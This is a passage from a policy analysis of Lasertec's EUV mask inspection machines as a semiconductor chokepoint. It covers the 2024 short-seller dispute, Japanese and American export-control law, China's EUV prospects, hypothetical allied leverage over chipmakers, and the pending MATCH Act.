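In June 2024, Scorpion Capital alleged that ACTIS didn't work, which, if true, would mean that Lasertec was not a chokepoint. As Sloan reported, Scorpion claimed that the machines had a "fatally flawed EUV light source" and that TSMC was so angry that it had stopped buying Lasertec's EUV machines. It also accused the company of overstating its inventory and profits. As a short seller, Scorpion stood to gain from a fall in Lasertec's shares, which dropped 7.5% on the day of the allegations, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Short Seller Targets Japan's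 Lasertec After Its Epic Rally* (2024).

Lasertec's *Statement Regarding Some Report in Circulation* (2024) denied improper accounting the same day but didn't mention the machines. The next day the company released sales and order figures by product, which showed steady growth in ACTIS orders, according to *JPMorgan maintains neutral rating on Lasertec shares amid controversy* (2024). Because the figures were by product, they couldn't show whether TSMC had stopped buying.

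An independent investigation that Lasertec commissioned later found no irregularities in the company's inventory of unfinished machines, the focus of the accounting allegations. GMT Research's *Lasertec Corp. (6920 JP)* (2024) reviewed the dispute and judged the allegations not proven. But GMT shared Scorpion's concern about excessive inventory and falling advance payments, which it thought probably meant demand was weaker than expected.

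The technical charge looks weak against TSMC's own record. *Actinic inspection improvement and application in high volume manufacturing for N3 node* (Chang, Tseng and colleagues, August 2024) described actinic machines in use in volume production and further improvements to the light source. Lasertec's staff were among the co-authors, so this isn't independent evidence, but TSMC would have little reason to put its name to a machine that didn't work. Some of the complaints may still have had a basis, since keeping the tin source stable was a real engineering problem, and Huang and colleagues called both actinic and existing DUV inspection costly.

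### High NA and larger masks

High NA scanners make inspection more demanding. They shrink the mask's pattern by a factor of four in one direction and eight in the other, so the A300 needs a different resolution in each direction. With six-inch masks, this also halves the area printed in one exposure, to 429 square millimetres. To print an 800-square-millimetre chip, the chipmaker has to divide a layer between two masks and join, or stitch, the two images on the wafer, and a fatal defect in either mask spoils the chip.

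Twelve-inch masks would remove the need for stitching. They would also let the scanner print more wafers, according to Evertiq's *ASML, TSMC to advance transition to large-format EUV photomasks* (2026). If scanners keep their present magnifications, a full field will need a pattern of about 104 by 264 millimetres, which is too long for a six-inch mask, at 152 millimetres wide. The pattern would have twice the area of today's, so inspecting it at the same speed would take twice as long. Inspection machines would also need new stages, vacuum chambers and handling equipment to hold the larger plate.

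Lasertec's installed machines would do little to help it win these orders, because KLA and Lasertec would both have to offer new ones. TSMC will probably have to choose its inspection machines around the end of this decade to meet its 2031 target for a pilot line. Sloan reported in 2024 that KLA was planning an EUV inspection machine but had not yet released it. The change to a new mask size would be a natural time to introduce one, and large customers would have good reason to encourage a second supplier.

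But a larger mask doesn't make the light source or the mirrors easier to build. Lasertec can adapt those from its existing machines, while a newcomer would have to develop them or find a partner. Five Chinese companies are working on EUV light sources for inspection, according to 凤凰网's *ASML的第二道防线被撕开缺口！国产量检测要用EUV了* (2026). Lasertec should also have customers for its current designs well after the first 12-inch line opens, because ASML expects chipmakers to start High NA production with six-inch masks, and today's EUV scanners will go on using them.

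## How Japan and its allies could use the chokepoint, and what limits them

Japan already requires a licence to export Lasertec's EUV inspection machines, so its government could block shipments to China without passing a new law. In May 2023 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to Japan's export control list, effective 23 July. These controls were Japan's part of the understanding with the United States and the Netherlands that Allen and Benson had analysed that March. METI's overview lists one of the 23 entries under inspection.

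Item 17 フ of Article 6 in METI's ordinance covers equipment designed to inspect mask blanks or patterned masks for EUV lithography. Because the wording doesn't specify what light the inspection machine uses, a DUV machine designed for EUV masks needs a licence just as an ACTIS does. A machine designed only for DUV masks falls outside the entry. Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* named Lasertec among the ten companies that make the listed tools.

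Item 17 also covers parts and accessories, and still did in April 2026. Related provisions cover programs for using the machines and the technology needed to design or manufacture them. METI revised seven of the 23 entries in 2024, according to its briefing that August, but did not change the one on mask inspection.

### How METI decides on a licence

The controls apply to every destination, as CSIS noted when it translated them, but exporters can use bulk licences, which cover many shipments, for 42 countries and regions that METI considers low-risk. In its comments on the draft rules, CISTEC, a non-governmental body that supports Japan's export control system, welcomed this as a way to protect supply to friendly chipmakers, including those in South Korea and Taiwan.

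Exporters need an individual licence for about 160 other countries, including China. According to a Q&A published by CISTEC, this is not an embargo, and METI may approve a sale if it sees no risk of military use. METI could therefore reject every application to export an ACTIS to China or approve one on conditions, and a new minister could change the policy without changing the rules.

### Gaps in Japanese law, and Washington's reach

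*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) found that Japan can add goods to its control list without waiting for an international agreement, but warned that the resulting controls are not equivalent to American ones. The list doesn't single out China or cover goods made abroad, and Japan's powers over buyers, uses and services are narrower.

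| What the government controls | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Yes, with rules specific to China | Yes, with the same list for all destinations |
| Sales to named buyers | Includes Chinese chip and AI companies | Only buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
| Unlisted goods for a given use | Includes making advanced chips in China | Only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
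| Services by its own people and companies | Includes support for making advanced chips in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Goods made abroad with its technology | Yes | No equivalent |

The gap in services matters for Lasertec, which earns a quarter of its revenue from services. A Lasertec engineer would need a licence to take a spare part or a software update to China, but might not need one just to adjust a machine or give advice. Serious repairs usually need parts, so METI could probably still stop a machine from running for long.

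Re-export is a bigger gap in principle. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank analysis finding that Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. Lasertec would find it harder to move production, because transferring its design and manufacturing technology also requires a licence. A customer in a third country might resell a machine to China, but there are few such machines, and a buyer would struggle to run one without Lasertec noticing.

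In 2025 Japan tightened its export rules for unlisted goods. If METI fears that a region of concern is buying through another country, it can now tell the exporter to apply for a licence, even when the sale is to one of Japan's most trusted partners (Baker McKenzie, 2025). This might let METI stop a suspicious sale of one of Lasertec's ordinary DUV machines.

The United States also claims authority over machines that Japanese companies make in Japan. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. A December 2024 version covers chipmaking equipment that contains any chip of American origin, and it counts a chip as American if American machines helped to make it. Allen and Goldston conclude that this definition covers effectively every chip in the world, and Lasertec's machines contain many chips. The United States exempted Japan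 and the Netherlands from this version because they had their own controls. It could withdraw the exemption, but enforcing the rule without Japan's cooperation would be harder. It has more direct authority over Lasertec's American subsidiary and its service engineers.

### If China has no EUV scanner

China can't buy EUV scanners. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping them there since 2019, after the first Trump administration showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the dangers. Without a scanner, a Chinese chipmaker with Lasertec's ACTIS could inspect EUV masks but couldn't use them to print chips. As long as that remains true, withholding Lasertec's machines has almost no effect on how many chips China can make.

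Refusing to sell Lasertec machines to China may still slow the country's preparation for EUV lithography. A Chinese mask shop could use a machine to learn how to make good blanks and masks before a scanner was ready, and Chinese engineers could study the machine's light source and optics. Refusing costs Japan little, because Lasertec sells so little to China.

The licence system could also help METI track Chinese work on EUV masks, since a company that applied to buy an actinic machine would reveal that it was doing such work. But a company that expected a refusal would have no reason to apply.

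### If China builds its own scanner

Lasertec would matter more if China could print chips with EUV. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV scanner in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. On either date, China would still have no production machine at the end of 2026.

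Chinese companies are working on inspection at the same time, including the five developing EUV light sources for it that 凤凰网 reported on in 2026. Lasertec's absence would therefore add delay only if inspection were ready later than the scanner:

added delay = date of adequate inspection − date of usable scanner (or zero, if inspection comes first)

Lasertec's history gives a rough idea of how long Chinese companies might take to develop inspection machines. The company had a prototype for inspecting blanks by 2013, sold its first blank inspection machine in 2017, and launched the A150 for patterned masks in 2019. If Chinese companies were at the 2013 stage in 2026 and kept the same pace, they would have a machine for patterned masks in 2032, two years after a scanner that arrived in 2030. They might go faster, since they know that the method works and can hire people who have worked on EUV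 light sources for the scanner, or slower, because they can't buy the best foreign parts.

China could still produce chips during those two years. Samsung and TSMC both started volume production before the A150 existed, and a Chinese chipmaker could likewise print wafers and check them for repeating defects. It could also build AI processors from several smaller chips, so that each mask held more than one copy of a chip and a defect spoiled a smaller share of them.

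But Samsung and TSMC had help that China would lack. They could buy blanks from suppliers that used Lasertec's actinic machine, and KLA could sell them its best DUV inspection tools. American controls restrict KLA's sales and support for advanced chipmaking in China, and Japan's export control list also covers the machines that deposit the mirror films on EUV masks. A Chinese chipmaker would have to develop blanks, blank inspection and mask inspection at the same time. The most likely result is perhaps a few years of low yields and slow introduction of new designs, caused mostly by the combination of controls. Withholding Lasertec's machines would probably add the most delay at the blank stage, where they have the fewest substitutes.

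### Advanced chips without EUV

China can also make AI chips without EUV, as SMIC already does with DUV scanners. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights found that a new Huawei phone processor was made with an improved version of SMIC's 7-nanometre process, still less dense than the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung had reached in 2020.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. The first figure is a forecast and the second is a plan, so neither shows how many chips SMIC has delivered.

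The method is expensive. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for its 5- and 7-nanometre processes, and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's. If a wafer cost 1.45 times as much and had a third of the yield, each working chip would cost about 4.4 times as much. The gap has probably narrowed since. A year later the same newspaper reported that the yield of Huawei's AI chips had risen from about 20% to nearly 40%.

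A government that subsidizes chipmaking can pay such costs, at least for military and other priority uses, though it can't easily produce at scale because extra exposures use up scanner time and low yields waste wafers. This limits how much withholding Lasertec's machines could add to denial. If China's DUV chips are good enough for its purposes, refusing it an actinic machine only affects how soon it can make better and cheaper chips.

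DUV production needs even more mask inspection, because splitting a layer over several exposures takes more masks. But KLA and Lasertec both make machines for DUV masks, and the EUV entry in Japan's list doesn't cover those machines. A government that wanted to use mask inspection against China's current production would have to control different products, with more suppliers and more machines already in place.

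### Withholding machines from allied chipmakers

Suppose instead that several governments agreed to limit AI development and wanted to make sure TSMC, Samsung and Intel complied. They might threaten to cut off Lasertec's sales to any chipmaker that supplied a developer in breach of the agreement. In this case, Lasertec could lose existing customers, all of which have working EUV scanners.

METI would have to act first, by revoking the bulk licence for the country concerned and refusing individual ones. It did something like this to South Korea, a friendly country, in 2019. The law lets METI control exports that would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security". METI could argue that dangerous AI does so, but that would be a new use of a law it has mainly applied to weapons.

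Other governments would also have to agree. If Washington disagreed, it could encourage KLA to offer substitutes and use trade and defence to put pressure on Tokyo. South Korea and Taiwan would be defending their largest companies. The Dutch government would be the most useful partner, since a chipmaker that lost ASML's support would soon have trouble printing chips at all. Dutch participation would make the coalition's threat much stronger, but it would also leave little need for Lasertec.

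The cost to Lasertec would also be far higher than the cost of refusing China. South Korea, the United States and Taiwan accounted for 74% of its sales in the nine months to March 2026. Japan might have to compensate the company, and the chipmakers would have a strong reason to pay for a second supplier.

Installed machines would keep running for a while after Lasertec's engineers left. The best clue to how long is the light source, which ran stably for a month in tests that TSMC and Lasertec published in 2023. That suggests the source needs servicing every few weeks. A chipmaker with trained staff and a good stock of parts could perhaps keep a machine going for several months, while one without either might lose it within weeks. These are guesses, since a customer's own skills would make a large difference.

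Even then, the factory could keep printing from masks it had already inspected, and new chip designs would be affected first. The threat would therefore work slowly, making it better suited to a long dispute over compliance than to stopping a dangerous training run.

### Do controls speed up their own failure?

Using Lasertec's position now could weaken it later if export controls push China to replace foreign tools sooner. Analysts at CSIS disagree about whether the controls have this effect. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industries* (2024) used market and research spending data to argue that China's drive for self-sufficiency came before the controls. William Reinsch and colleagues argued the same year that the controls were speeding up the replacement of American tools, as Chinese chipmakers turned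 to domestic and other foreign suppliers.

The dates support Allen on China's intentions. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced Made in China 2025 the following year, both before October 2022. Toolmakers also did not lose the Chinese market straight away. A *Financial Times* analysis cited by Allen and Goldston put China's imports of chipmaking equipment at $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Around half of Japan's equipment sales went to China in the first three quarters of 2024.

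But those figures fit Reinsch's argument too. Much of the buying was stockpiling before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect, which gives China time to develop replacements. And a government can want domestic tools that its chipmakers are unwilling to use. Before the controls, SMIC had good commercial reasons to buy the best foreign machine. The controls gave it a reason to accept a worse Chinese one and help the supplier improve it.

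Allen's argument seems stronger for actinic inspection. Because of the Dutch controls, a Chinese company that wants to use EUV has to build its own scanner, and a company that decides to do so will want its own inspection machine whatever Japan does. Reinsch's argument applies better to DUV mask inspection, where Chinese chipmakers are already customers and a ban would leave them ready to buy from a local competitor.

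### Chinese retaliation and the limits of a middle power

If Japan withheld Lasertec's machines from China, it would risk losing more than the company's sales there. Chinese officials responded to Japan's January 2025 plans for further controls by reserving the right to take "necessary measures". Tokyo Electron and other Japanese toolmakers sell far more to China than Lasertec does, and Japanese carmakers need Chinese minerals. Retaliation might well hurt these companies rather than Lasertec, and they would then lobby against the controls.

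China has already restricted trade with Japan. Since 8 September 2026, importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used to deposit thin films on chips, have had to pay deposits of up to 99.2% to Chinese customs. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, describe this as one of several measures, along with Chinese export controls on Japanese firms. Relations worsened in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. Because the dispute is about Taiwan, these measures aren't evidence that Japanese export controls alone would provoke a similar response. The dispute could make Tokyo more willing to restrict trade, since relations are already bad, or more careful, since China could take further measures.

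The Netherlands' experience with Nexperia is a warning about the limits of a middle power's chokepoint. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the country. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips from its territory, carmakers warned of production stoppages, and the Dutch government suspended its order less than two months after issuing it. Dutch control over ASML, a much stronger position than Japan has with Lasertec, prevented neither the export block nor the disruption that followed.

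Japan also relies on the United States for its defence, so it would find it very hard to use Lasertec against American wishes, though it could use the company fairly easily for a purpose that Washington shares. Much of the leverage may therefore belong to Washington. A Japanese government that wanted something in return, such as a say in the rules for AI, would do best to bargain before agreeing to new controls.

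### The MATCH Act

American politicians have pressed the Japanese government for years to go further. In October 2024 the leaders of the House of Representatives' committee on China wrote to Japan's ambassador asking for "urgent action" on equipment sales. Congress is now close to passing a law that would put a deadline on such requests.

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment and its servicing. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from those countries, according to *Roundup* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in late November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". His government's priority was to get the MATCH Act removed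 from the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the defence package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that negotiators had replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement that companies get American permission. As of 4 December the package had not been released, and the MATCH Act was not law.

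Faisal names ASML and Tokyo Electron as the companies affected, not Lasertec. Japan already licenses Lasertec's EUV machines, so the bill would probably have little effect on new sales of them to China. It could have more effect on servicing, where Japanese law is weakest, and on DUV inspection machines if Washington decided to include them. METI would then have to choose between writing stricter rules itself and letting the Commerce Department apply American ones to Japanese companies.
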